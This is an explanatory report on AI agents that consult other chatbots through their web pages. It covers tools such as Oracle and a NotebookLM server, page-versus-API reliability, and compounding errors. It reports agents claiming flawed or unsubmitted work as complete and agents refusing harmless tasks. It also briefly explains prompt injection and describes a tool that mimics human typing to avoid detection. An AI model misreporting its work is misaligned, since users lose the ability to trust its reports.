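# Risks of AI agents that operate other AI systems through web pages

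## What it means for one AI system to use another through its web page

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Some agents can operate a web browser by looking at the page, clicking, scrolling and typing, so they can use most websites that a person can. Some of those websites give access to other AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators. An agent can open one, type a prompt, wait for the answer and reply. The agent using the browser is the *driving agent*, and the system that answers is the *consulted AI*.

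Suppose a developer runs a small online shop. Her coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code in her project, has just rewritten the module that charges customers' cards. She wants a different model to review it before it goes live. She already pays for another company's chatbot, so she tells the agent to ask there. The agent opens the chatbot's page in her browser, where she is already signed in. It pastes in the module, asks for a review, waits a few minutes, reads the reply, asks a question about one finding and then edits the code. The chatbot's company receives the module and the agent's questions under the developer's name, though neither it nor the agent's company arranged the exchange.

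Similar arrangements are already in use. The open-source tool *oracle* bundles a prompt with code files for another AI to answer. The instructions for coding agents in skills.sh's *oracle* make ChatGPT in the browser the default. In 2025, an agent in AI Village, an experiment in which AI models work on their own computers, made images in ChatGPT. But researchers have rarely tested agents that use another AI through its web page. Most of the evidence about the risks comes from agents that reach another model through code, or from browser agents on ordinary websites such as shops and forums.

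### The agent, the page and the account

A *browser agent* is an AI model run in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of an early model of this kind, describes the steps. The software adds a screenshot to the model's context, which is the text and images the model works from. The model reasons about what to do next, taking into account earlier screenshots and actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

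OpenAI's current developer guide to computer use describes two ways of connecting a model to the screen. In one, the model returns a list of actions, such as a left click at the point (405, 157) followed by typing a word, and the developer's software carries them out. In the other, which OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, the model writes a short program that operates the browser, so one step can include many actions.

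The agent operates a *web interface*, the page of text boxes, buttons and menus that a service provides for people. Many services also have an *application programming interface*, or API, which is a documented way for software to send requests and get structured replies. Google Cloud's *Create and manage notebooks (API)*, a manual for the business version of Google's research assistant Gemini Notebook, describes both ways to get a notebook's identifier. A program that creates a notebook through the API gets back a record with the identifier in a field named "notebookId". A person opens the notebook in a browser and copies the identifier from the page's address. A browser agent has to find information the way the person does, so when it consults a chatbot, it has to work out which part of the page is the answer.

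The service also has to identify the user. A program that calls an API usually does this by sending a key or token. A browser agent relies on a *logged-in session*, in which the website treats the browser as a particular user. This is usually because the browser holds cookies, small pieces of data that the site stored when the user signed in. The session state is kept in the browser, separate from the agent's own record of its work. OpenAI warns developers that continuing a model's conversation does not restore a browser session or a login. The coding agent might therefore have a full record of yesterday's review and still get a sign-in page today. The account can also stay logged in after the agent has lost its record of why it opened the site.

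Whatever the agent reads on the page enters the same context as its instructions. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, which is text from an outsider that an AI model reads as content but follows as an instruction. OpenAI identified this risk when it released its first browser agent in January 2025, and its current guide tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted. Under that rule, text on a page can never grant permission or override the user. The rule is harder to apply to the payment review than to a stray comment on a shopping site, because the developer sent the agent to the page so that the text there would influence her code.

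### Products that can control a browser in late 2026

OpenAI released Operator, its first product with this ability, to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025. The model behind it completed 58.1% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on imitation shops, forums and similar sites, compared with 78.2% for people. ChatGPT Agent followed in July 2025. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an agent that can plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients.

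On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. Its cloud version has its own Chrome browser, which runs without a visible window. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) had it load a website and extract the headings, and found it could also fill in forms and take screenshots.

On 15 October 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's extension for Chrome so that ChatGPT can control tabs in the browser people already have open (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). In Chat mode, ChatGPT can gather information from the user's open tabs. In Work mode, it can control them, including to send messages, fill out forms and download files. OpenAI advertised the extension for all ChatGPT plans, but Rijo could not establish whether every plan includes tab control. When Willison wrote in August, Work was available only to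 people who paid $20 a month or more. Google offers a similar feature, "auto browse" in Gemini in Chrome, which it lists among the benefits of its AI Ultra subscription for users in the United States.

The extension matters for the payment review because a fresh cloud browser has none of the developer's cookies, so somebody has to sign in there before an agent can use her chatbot account. An extension works in tabs where, as Rijo points out, the user has typically signed in already. One of those tabs may well be another company's chatbot.

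### Why anyone would go through the page

The simplest reason for an agent to use another AI system through its web page is that the system has no API. But claims that a product has no API go out of date quickly, and some are only partly right to begin with. One example is Gemini Notebook, which works from documents that the user supplies and was called NotebookLM until July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). Google's *Gemini Notebook API*, last updated on 19 November 2026, describes an API in public preview that lets programs create notebooks and fill them with web pages, videos and files. However, that overview lists no method for asking a notebook a question, which is what an agent using the product would want to do.

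The business manual has the same gap. It covers creating, retrieving, listing, deleting and sharing notebooks, but not querying them. In the forum post *NotebookLM Enterprise API*, a customer who had recently bought a licence reported that there seemed to be no way to query a notebook from their company's own software. Google therefore documents an API for managing notebooks, but a user who wants answers may still have reason to send an agent to the web page. That could change soon, since Google calls the preview early, keeps a public roadmap for it, and already offers a separate server that coding agents can connect to.

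The image generator Midjourney seems to be a clearer case. Staniul's guide *8 Best Midjourney APIs & Their Cost (Working in 2026)*, updated in October 2026, reports that Midjourney has no official API and that unofficial services fill the gap by automating the website through a customer's own account. The guide is a weak source, and Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) do not mention an API. The terms forbid customers to use automated tools to access the service or make images with it. If Staniul is right, the web page is the only way to use Midjourney, and a browser agent has no permission to use it.

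Other users go to the page for a particular model or setting. Comparing two parts of ChatGPT, Willison wrote in August 2026 that the Pro version of GPT-5.6 appeared to be exclusive to Chat, with no equivalent in Work. Developers can also use a "pro mode" for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 through the API, according to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Pro on the website runs on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and developers can call that model directly. ChatGPT may add its own instructions and tools, so the two routes may give different answers, but the developer in the example could get something close to a Pro review without opening a browser. Regular Chat is also behind on OpenAI's newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra is available in Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, while regular Chat keeps its existing choices.

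Google's Deep Think, a reasoning mode for scientific and engineering problems, was a better example in February 2026. AI Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, but Google offered API access only to selected researchers, engineers and enterprises (*Gemini 3 Deep Think*), who had to apply for it (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands Gemini Deep Think for research, APIs*). Subscribers without API access had to use the app.

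Whether a subscription costs less than the API depends on how much the agent uses the model. API providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists that model's price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a promotional rate that OpenAI promised until at least 21 November 2026. If the payment module is 50,000 tokens long and the review is 5,000, the review costs about 30 cents, and the $100 price of a subscription would pay for more than 300 of them through the API. A subscription is therefore a poor bargain for an occasional second opinion. It looks better when the model reasons at length, which uses many more tokens, or when the agent asks questions all day. It looks best for someone like the developer, who already pays for the chatbot and can ask another question at no extra cost.

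OpenAI caps the use of GPT-6 Pro even for Pro subscribers. It also counts use in Chat separately from use in Work and Codex, so a person who has used up the coding allowance has a further reason to send an agent to the chat page. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT switches automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort once the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance runs out. An agent that did not check which model was active could mistake GPT-5.6's review of the payment code for one by GPT-6 Pro.

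### What counts and what does not

An AI agent that uses another AI system through its web page acts as a user of the site. It works under a person's account, with controls that the provider made for a person. The same model may also answer requests through an API, but there the provider expects software to call and has settled in advance what the software may ask for and what form the reply will take. Yang and colleagues describe a future web in which agents deal with each other directly and use both APIs and web pages. In their example, an agent does both while booking a flight. A risk assessment needs to distinguish the two because a provider may not know that an agent is using its web page.

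Delegating to subagents is also different from using another AI system through its web page. GPT-6 Astra can divide a job among other agents that work in parallel, and OpenAI's guide includes sample instructions for making it delegate more. If the coding agent had a subagent review its payment module, one company would supply both models and the channel between them, and no chatbot account would be involved.

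A fixed script can also type into a chatbot's page. The unofficial Midjourney services typically use Selenium, a tool that carries out browser steps written by a programmer. Such a script has no model to read the reply and choose the next step, so there is no driving agent. However, a browser agent may also write scripts as it works, as OpenAI recommends, so the presence of a script doesn't show whether an agent is driving. That depends on whether a model decides what to ask and what to do with the answer.

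A browser agent can end up using another AI system without anyone intending it. For example, a user tells the agent to move a flight to the following day, but the airline's page won't allow the change and a support chat opens. The agent types its request, a chatbot offers a later flight for a fee, and the agent asks for something cheaper. This still counts as one AI system using another, because one model writes the messages and another answers them, even though the agent may not detect that it is talking to an AI. Unlike a chatbot that a developer pays for to review her code, this one is run by the airline to deal with its customers, so the agent is in effect negotiating with it. If a human employee takes over the chat halfway through, the agent is no longer using another AI system, though it might not detect the change.

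Suppose an agent working in an online document editor presses a button marked "AI summary" and reads the summary a model produces. This case falls just outside the definition, because a consulted AI receives prompts from the driving agent, and here the editor's makers fixed the request in advance and the button gives the agent no way to reply. If the editor also has a box for questions about the document and the agent types one, the case falls inside the definition. The button alone still poses some of the same dangers. The summary may be wrong, and it may include a sentence that somebody planted in the document, which the agent could take as an instruction.

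## How an agent prompts, reads and continues a conversation on a web page

To get a review from a chatbot's page, the developer's coding agent has to find the text box, detect when the answer is complete and copy it out. Its model can do this directly, checking the page before each action, or the agent can call a tool whose fixed script operates the page and returns the answer as text. The coding agent is the driving agent in both cases.

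Three open-source, script-based tools have detailed public documentation. Oracle and pi-oracle send prompts and files from coding agents to chatbots. The NotebookLM server lets agents question Google's research assistant, now called Gemini Notebook. The tools' developers wrote this documentation, so it is good evidence of how the tools are meant to work but weaker evidence of how often they work as intended.

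### One exchange, step by step

The agent first opens the page and checks that the account is logged in. A text box doesn't prove this, because a logged-out page may also have one, according to the design document for pi-oracle (June 2026). The tool's script therefore checks the page's address, text and controls. It stops if the site requires a login or proof that the user is human, and it retries once if the site seems to be down.

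The agent then has to choose a model by opening a menu on the chatbot's page and finding the right label. The script described in Oracle's *Browser Mode*, a document from the time of GPT-5.4, finds the label using rules of thumb that the developer has to update whenever OpenAI changes the page. In that version, requesting an older Pro model by name selects the newest Pro model in the menu, so an agent can get a different model from the one it requested. The script can also skip the menu and use whatever model is already active.

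The agent then enters the prompt and the files. Oracle pastes the text of the files into the message box if it totals no more than about 60,000 characters, and otherwise uploads the files. The payment module in the earlier example is 50,000 tokens long, or roughly 200,000 characters, so Oracle would upload it. If the agent pressed "send" before the upload finished, the chatbot would get a request to review code that it didn't have, so Oracle waits until the page shows the attachment and enables the send button. pi-oracle attaches the archive and confirms the upload before it fills in the prompt.

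After submitting the prompt, the agent has to decide when the answer is complete. A program that uses OpenAI's API can check a status field for the word "completed". On a web page, the agent has to infer completion from signs such as text that has stopped changing. These signs can be misleading because a model that reasons at length may add nothing to the page for minutes. In a long conversation, the agent could also mistake an earlier, complete answer for the new one. To prevent this, pi-oracle looks for completion only in the current turn.

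Oracle extracts the answer by pressing the site's copy button, which gives it the text in Markdown, a format that preserves headings and code blocks. An agent that works from screenshots has to read the text from the image, which is riskier for a code review, where one wrong character in a variable name can matter.

The agent's model then has to judge the answer, which none of the three scripts does. skills.sh's *Oracle (CLI)* (2026) tells agents to treat the output as advisory and verify it against the code and its tests. For example, if the chatbot reports that the payment module can charge a card twice, the coding agent could write a test that submits the same order twice and checks for a second charge.

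Finally, the agent either stops or asks a follow-up question. It can ask in the same conversation, where the site already has the module and the first answer, so it only needs to type the new question. pi-oracle saves the conversation's web address and opens it in a fresh browser for each follow-up, rather than keeping a tab open. It also blocks two jobs from running in the same conversation at once.

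### Screenshots, page structure and code

An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person sees, including images and greyed-out buttons. Its main limitation is that a screenshot shows only the visible part of the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the example of a button further down the page, which the agent may have to scroll to before it can select it, whereas an agent that reads the page's structure may find it at once. An agent that uses screenshots also has to read a long code review one screenful at a time. Its clicks can land in the wrong place if the developer's software shrinks a screenshot to save tokens and doesn't convert the model's coordinates back to the original size.

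The second approach uses the page's underlying structure. A browser stores a page as a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM). The page's full code is usually too long to give to a model at every step. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a test of how easily outsiders can redirect agents, therefore uses the accessibility tree, a shorter tree that browsers build for screen readers and similar aids. It gives the role and label of each element, such as a button named "Send".

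*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test environment in which an agent acts on such a tree. Each interactive element has a short identifier, such as "a51", which the model outputs instead of a screen position. The software keeps only the elements that are visible and clickable. It also caps the model's input at 26,000 tokens and replaces the oldest turns with a short summary when the conversation would exceed that limit. These settings may work well on the test's imitation of Amazon, but they would work badly for the payment review. The paragraphs of a chatbot's answer are not clickable, so a strict filter could remove the text the agent needs, and the module alone is almost twice as long as the cap.

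The quality of the accessibility tree also depends on how well developers labelled the parts of the site. Many commercial sites don't fully meet the accessibility guidelines, so some designs combine the tree with screenshots (*Building Browser Agents* (2025)). There is little evidence here on how much adding screenshots helps. *It's a TRAP!* compared the two approaches on a calendar site, where Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 12.5% of tasks with the tree alone and 8.6% with screenshots added. The difference was not statistically significant, with about 105 runs of each kind. This result doesn't settle the question because the test used one old model on one site and success rates were low.

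Comparisons of this kind are also easy to get wrong. *ComponentBench* (2026) gives agents the same tasks with a screenshot and the tree, with numbered marks drawn over the screenshot, with the screenshot alone, and with Browser-Use, a popular library for controlling browsers. An agent using Browser-Use can take up to four actions in each of its 20 steps, while the others can take only one. If it does better, part of the reason may be that it can take up to 60 extra actions, rather than what it sees of the page.

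In the third approach, the model writes code to operate the page. A single step can then fill in the prompt, press "send", check the page every few seconds and return the finished text. This is particularly useful with a slow chatbot, because OpenAI's sample program stops with an error after 20 responses from the model. An agent that looked at the page every 30 seconds would reach that limit in ten minutes, perhaps before the answer arrived.

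The drawback is that the model receives only what its code returns. If the code picks the wrong element, it may return an earlier answer with no sign of an error. OpenAI guards against this in its sample instructions by telling the model to inspect a screenshot before it acts and to check the screen again after a short group of actions. It also advises developers to verify the outcome in the application rather than rely on the model's final message.

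With any of the three approaches, the page can change between the agent's observation and its action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the security holes that this gap creates. Chatbot pages are especially prone to change because each new line of an answer can push the buttons below it further down. An agent that clicks where a button was in its last screenshot may miss it.

### Oracle

Oracle is a program that a coding agent runs from the command line. Pkg Stats' *@steipete/oracle* reproduces the documentation for version 0.12.0. The default model listed there is GPT-5.5 Pro, so the documentation predates GPT-6 Pro.

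The agent gives Oracle a prompt and a list of file patterns, which can, for example, include every TypeScript file in a folder but exclude the tests. Oracle bundles the matching files with the prompt. It can also report how many tokens each file adds and show a preview without sending anything. skills.sh recommends choosing the "fewest files that still contain the truth". The agent's choice of files affects the quality of the review. If the payment module calls a function in another file and the agent leaves that file out, the chatbot has to infer what the function does.

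Oracle can send the bundle through an API, paste it into ChatGPT in Chrome, or copy it to the clipboard for a person to paste. If the user hasn't specified a route, it uses the API when it finds an OpenAI key and the browser when it doesn't. Oracle also has a "browser" mode for Gemini, which relies on the user's login as the ChatGPT mode does, but sends requests directly to Google's site with the cookies from the user's Chrome instead of operating the page as a person would. The steps above therefore apply only to the ChatGPT mode.

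A browser run with GPT-5.5 Pro normally takes about ten minutes to an hour, according to skills.sh. The default limit in the GPT-5.4 version of the browser documentation was 20 minutes, so with that limit many runs would time out before the chatbot had finished. Oracle leaves the tab open and stores the session so that the agent can reconnect later and collect the answer. The user can also set it to reconnect automatically. In one documented example, it first tries 30 seconds after the timeout and then every two minutes.

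Agents that use Oracle have instructions to reconnect rather than run the request again. An agent that sees a timeout may well assume that the request failed, but a second run would use more of the subscription's Pro allowance and leave the agent with two answers that might disagree.

Oracle stores each browser session in a folder on the user's computer, with a transcript and any files the chatbot produced. If the run was a single question outside a ChatGPT project, Oracle archives the conversation in ChatGPT, where the user can still find it. Several agents can share one ChatGPT login. By default, they can have about three tabs open in total, and further runs wait in a queue.

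The agent can also supply follow-up prompts in advance. In the documentation's example, Oracle asks ChatGPT to review a migration plan, then to challenge its own recommendation, and then to give a final decision. Oracle never writes follow-ups itself. Because the agent writes them before it has seen any answer, it can ask ChatGPT to reconsider but can't ask about a specific claim in the answer, such as why ChatGPT thinks line 212 charges the card twice.

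Oracle's advice on which route to use is inconsistent. The documentation on Pkg Stats calls the API "the most reliable path" and browser automation experimental, and it recommends the API or manual pasting. The skills.sh instructions tell agents to use the API only when they explicitly want it. The project's home page, steipete's *One CLI · Every Pro agent*, says the API is for reliability and the browser is for users who don't want to pay for API use or who want the Pro tier. An agent that reads only the skills.sh instructions will therefore use the browser by default, and may never learn that the developer considers it less reliable.

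### The NotebookLM server

The NotebookLM server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. The coding agent calls a tool named "ask_question", and the server opens the notebook in Chrome, enters the question and returns the answer. When the project began, most people could not use an official API. Google released one for the enterprise edition in September 2025 but had not released one for the consumer edition by 25 October, according to nblm-rs, an unofficial program for using the enterprise API.

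The documentation for the first version of PleasePrompto's *NotebookLM MCP Server* describes the server as a way to stop copying and pasting between NotebookLM and a code editor. Its main example is a conversation between two AI systems. A user asks Claude to build a Gmail spam filter in n8n, a tool for automating tasks, and gives it a notebook with n8n's documentation. Claude asks NotebookLM how n8n connects to Gmail, then how to decode the body of an email, how to parse a model's output, and what to do if a request fails. After the fourth answer, Claude writes the filter. The developer reports that the filter worked on the first try, but this is one demonstration chosen to promote the tool.

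Claude's questions in this example adapt to the needs of the task, which Oracle's prepared follow-ups can't do. But the first version also influenced whether Claude continued, by adding a reminder about follow-up questions to the answers. Version 2.0.0 turns the reminder off by default, which leaves the decision to Claude.

The documentation for version 2.0.0, also by PleasePrompto, describes how the server keeps a conversation going. The user logs in once, and the server reuses the saved login. Each conversation has a session identifier, which the agent includes with its next question to continue that conversation. The server allows ten sessions at a time and closes any that has been idle for 15 minutes. An agent that spent 20 minutes writing code between two questions would therefore lose its session unless the user had changed the idle limit.

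The server waits up to ten minutes for an answer. In the first version, the limit was two minutes and users couldn't change it. The longer limit makes the server less likely to time out before a slow answer arrives, but an agent may wait ten minutes before it finds out that something has gone wrong.

NotebookLM shows its citations in a panel on the page, and the server can extract them once the answer stops changing. The agent can have them inserted into the text, added as footnotes, or returned as a structured list of each source's title, an excerpt and sometimes a link. By default, the server returns only the answer's text, so an agent that doesn't ask for the citations loses the easiest way to check the answer. The server labels every answer as AI-generated, with or without citations.

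Some tools imitate human input. This one simulates human typing, mouse movements and pauses by default. In the first version's documentation, the developer warned that Google might still detect or flag the automation and recommended using a separate Google account.

In a later copy of the documentation, PleasePrompto announces that the repository is archived as of September 2026 and will get no further updates, fixes or support. PleasePrompto gives no reason but warns that the server may stop working when the services it depends on change. Other people can copy the code and maintain it, but if nobody does, a redesign of the notebook page could disable the server for everyone who still uses it.

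### What the script does and what the model decides

pi-oracle has the clearest division of labour of the three tools. It is an extension for a coding agent called pi, and it can consult ChatGPT or Grok. The agent reads the project, decides which files the chatbot needs and writes the prompt. A separate script packs the files, starts its own browser, goes through the steps on the page and saves the answer. Meanwhile the agent stops working. When the script finishes, or gives up after 90 minutes, it tries to wake the agent with a message.

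The developer first tried to control the user's own Chrome, but switching tabs brought the window to the front and interrupted the user's typing. pi-oracle's documentation also presents the script as an alternative to having the main agent operate chatbot pages itself.

The agent still has to judge which files to send. Oracle's instructions favour a small selection, while pi-oracle's encourage the agent to include as much relevant context as the site accepts, up to 250 MB for ChatGPT and 200 MB for Grok. For a broad question, the agent usually sends the whole project. If the archive is too large, the agent has to choose what to leave out, and it can make at most two attempts in total. A script can measure the archive, but deciding whether the chatbot needs the test files, for example, requires some understanding of the question.

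A script does the same thing every time and uses no model calls while it waits, but it depends on the page staying the same. The documentation for both Oracle and pi-oracle warns that chatbot sites change. A browser agent that looks at the page might cope with a renamed button that would stop a script.

A script also limits what an agent can notice. If the page shows that ChatGPT has switched to a weaker model because the Pro allowance ran out, an agent looking at the page may notice. A coding agent using a script gets only the text the script returns, so it will learn of the switch only if the programmer made the script report it. Oracle can record the active model's label, which helps, but the agent still has to read the record.

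### Asking several chatbots in separate tabs

An agent can also put the same question to several chatbots. *Day 9*, an undated blog post by Vesper, apparently an AI agent, describes asking Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude how to launch Chitin Lens, a tool that gives agents access to a browser. Each chatbot had its own tab and login. A script tracked which chatbot was in which tab, sent the prompts and collected the answers, which the agent then combined into a plan. The agent's owner already paid for all three subscriptions, so there was no additional API cost.

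Gemini recommended putting most of the effort into a demonstration video, ChatGPT suggested presenting the product as assistive technology, and Claude advised documenting its security first. Vesper calls the result a consensus, but only one of its four points, to make the product open source, came from all three chatbots. The other three came from one chatbot each. The agent selected and combined the advice, so a different model given the same answers might have produced a different plan. The post also doesn't compare this method with asking a single chatbot three times, so it can't show that using three companies' models improved the result.

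For each additional chatbot, an agent has to check another login, read another menu and wait for another answer. Oracle can also send one question to several models, but it uses their APIs. If one model fails, Oracle can still save the other answers and record which model failed and the type of error. An agent working through tabs has to keep that record itself, and if it confuses two tabs, it may attribute an answer to the wrong company's model.

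## Reliability: errors from the page, from the answer and from repetition

A chatbot's review of the payment module can go wrong in several ways. The coding agent may misuse the page by pressing the wrong button, copying an unfinished answer as if it were final, or asking its follow-up in a new conversation where the chatbot no longer has the module. The chatbot may also make a mistake, such as reporting a double charge that the code can't produce. Either mistake can carry over into later exchanges. If the agent accepts the false report, it will probably ask how to fix the double charge, and the chatbot will probably suggest a fix.

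These failures need different remedies, even though they look alike to the developer, who in each case gets edited code and a message that the review is finished. Checking the screen again can catch an unfinished answer, but not a false claim that the agent copied correctly.

### Mistakes in operating the page

The best models now rarely fail at clicking and typing. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gives results for 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the agents saw only as screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%. A program graded the saved files and gave partial credit, so 98% is the average share of the work done correctly, not the share of tasks completed without a mistake. Five models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen was a bigger problem, causing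 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited.

The agents rarely reported these losses. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, they reported 349 as done without naming any limitation. An agent's statement that it copied the whole review is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Agents have done much worse on live websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 sites, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The test software blocked the final request, so no order went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Some sites blocked the agents as bots, and some agents refused harmless tasks or stopped just before the last step. *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (机器之心, 2026),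 a Chinese report on the study, describes a food order that GPT-5.4 reported as correct but never submitted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 120 browser actions in its failed runs and 64 in its successful ones, because agents often kept retrying when they met an obstacle.

Those models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a better model may be unable to use a site that blocks automation, and a chatbot's site can block it too.

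Agents also score low on other tests, for reasons that have little to do with the browser. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), agents had to find information on the web and turn it into documents, spreadsheets or slides, and most almost never fully succeeded. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents with leading models failed to complete four tasks in ten on ShellBench, which uses emails, receipts and other files instead of web pages. *WebFovea* (2026) cites a test on 800 live websites in which reaching the right page was a poor predictor of completing the task. Consulting a chatbot takes only a little browser work, so the office result is probably the better guide to how well agents do that part. The lower figures are a better guide to whether the agent will do something useful with the answer.

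TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, from September 2026, reported that none of the 45 agents in a study by the company Decodo got full marks. According to *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026), Decodo's researchers first rated how clearly each vendor documented ten functions, and then tried out selected claims. The scores are therefore not success rates, and Claude for Chrome's 18 points out of 20 don't mean that it succeeds nine times in ten. The ChatGPT extension got 14 points, but that was before the October update that let ChatGPT control tabs.

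The best evidence on errors specific to chatbot pages comes from researchers who had to work around them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used scripts to question ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their web pages. One of the pages turned pasted prompts of several paragraphs into file attachments, so the scripts had to type them instead. The scripts accepted an answer as complete only when two separate signs on the page indicated that it was. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found that ChatGPT's copy button left out the short introduction that GPT-5.4 Thinking displayed before its answer, so they had to select the full text by hand. An agent or script that relied on the copy button would have missed the introduction every time.

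### Which model wrote the answer

Even a perfectly copied answer may come from a different model than the agent asked for. As described above, a script can pick the wrong entry in the model menu, and ChatGPT switches to a weaker model when the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance runs out. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that likewise sent some requests to a weaker model. A request to look for exploitable flaws in payment code might well trigger such a safeguard, and the agent could then mistake the weaker model's review for Fable's.

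Even when the model is the right one, the account can affect the answer. If the chatbot's memory is on, it may draw on the developer's earlier conversations. For example, if she explained to it last month why her refund logic was sound, the agent may get a gentler review than it would from a new account, and it has no record of that earlier conversation.

Companies can also change the system behind a web page without telling anyone. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Around the end of October 2025, Grok's web page gave ratings from 10 to 92. By 8–11 November, it almost always gave 70 to 75, although xAI, the company behind Grok, had documented no new version. The average rating through the API was 24.8 in both periods. An agent that had tested the page in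 October would have had no warning that its results no longer applied.

In February 2026, Scarso and colleagues found an even larger gap under a single model name. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim an average of 75 through the API, but on the web page it answered 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs. This is a small study of one claim. The API runs also used a setting that reduces randomness, which may explain some of the extra variation on the web page but would not explain a shift from 75 to 0.

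### The same question through the page and through the API

Wang and colleagues made the most careful comparison of the web page and the API. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions to seven models through both. The questions came from nine benchmarks covering school maths, science, common sense, factual knowledge, social bias and flattery. Scripts submitted each question five times, always in a new chat with memory off. Answers through the API were right 3.4 percentage points more often on average. They were also more consistent. Two attempts at the same question had the same outcome, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the page.

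The gap between API and page scores varied a lot by model and test. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which the model fills a blank in a sentence, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the page. GPT-5.3 Instant did better on the page than through the API in the tests of social bias and sentence completion. On social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse on the page, so an agent that picks a model from the menu by published scores may pick the worse one.

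Wang and colleagues write that using the page can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the 4.5-point difference they give between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant is the average size of the change on each benchmark, whether up or down. Overall, the newer version scored 1.3 points lower.

The researchers couldn't determine why accuracy differs between the chat page and the API. AI companies generally don't disclose which version of a model answers on the page, so it may differ from the one offered under a similar name through the API. Chat pages also add hidden instructions. When the researchers added published approximations of those instructions to their API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as those on the page, but the gap in accuracy remained. Changing the API's randomness settings had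 no significant effect on accuracy.

Most of these questions had short answers. Longer answers may differ between the page and the API more in form than in substance, at least in medicine. Pu and colleagues submitted 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the API, three times each. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words on the page and 268 through the API, but the medical content differed only slightly more between the two routes than between repeated answers through one route. On the page, 98% of answers also included an invitation to continue, either a question or an offer of more help, compared with 71% through the API. With GPT-5.4, such invitations were less common on the page (67%) than through the API (99%). They could matter to a driving agent, because each one it accepts adds another exchange in which something can go wrong.

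Tone and caution don't differ in a consistent direction either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the chat page as through the API. But ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat page. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API. In its documentation, Oracle prefers the API for reliability, and Wang and colleagues' results support that on average, though not for every model or task.

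### How errors add up over repeated exchanges

A small error rate matters more when an agent asks many questions. Let *p* be the probability that one exchange goes right, from typing the question to using the answer. If errors are independent, so that an error in one exchange does not change the chance of an error in another, then *n* exchanges all go right with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 98% of exchanges right would therefore complete a conversation of 20 exchanges without an error only about two-thirds of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

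In this model, a check that finds and repairs a share *c* of the errors raises the probability that an exchange ends up right from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.8, that is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.996, so the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%.

| Exchanges | All right, no check | All right, check repairs 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
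| 50 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

These figures are illustrative. The 98% from the office tasks is an average of partial scores, not a measured value of *p*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks and lost points only on the two that require following a drawn line.

When errors cluster like this, the formula overestimates the risk of error for most jobs and underestimates it for a few. Suppose the agent never makes an error on 98 payment modules in 100 because they are easy to review, but gets every exchange wrong on the other two. Its average accuracy is still 98%, but 98% of its conversations will be free of errors, however long they are, and the rest will be wrong throughout.

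The formula also assumes that checking never does harm. In practice, a reviewer sometimes objects to correct code, and the agent may then break it. If that happens in 1% of correct exchanges, the probability of getting through 20 exchanges falls from 0.92 to about 0.76. Above about 1.6%, the developer would be better off without the check. For a coding agent that is already good, false alarms can therefore matter as much as missed bugs.

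### Errors that different models share

*c* depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose the chatbot would make half of the coding agent's errors too, and repairs 80% of the rest. It then repairs only 40% overall, and the probability of getting through 20 exchanges is about 0.79 instead of 0.92.

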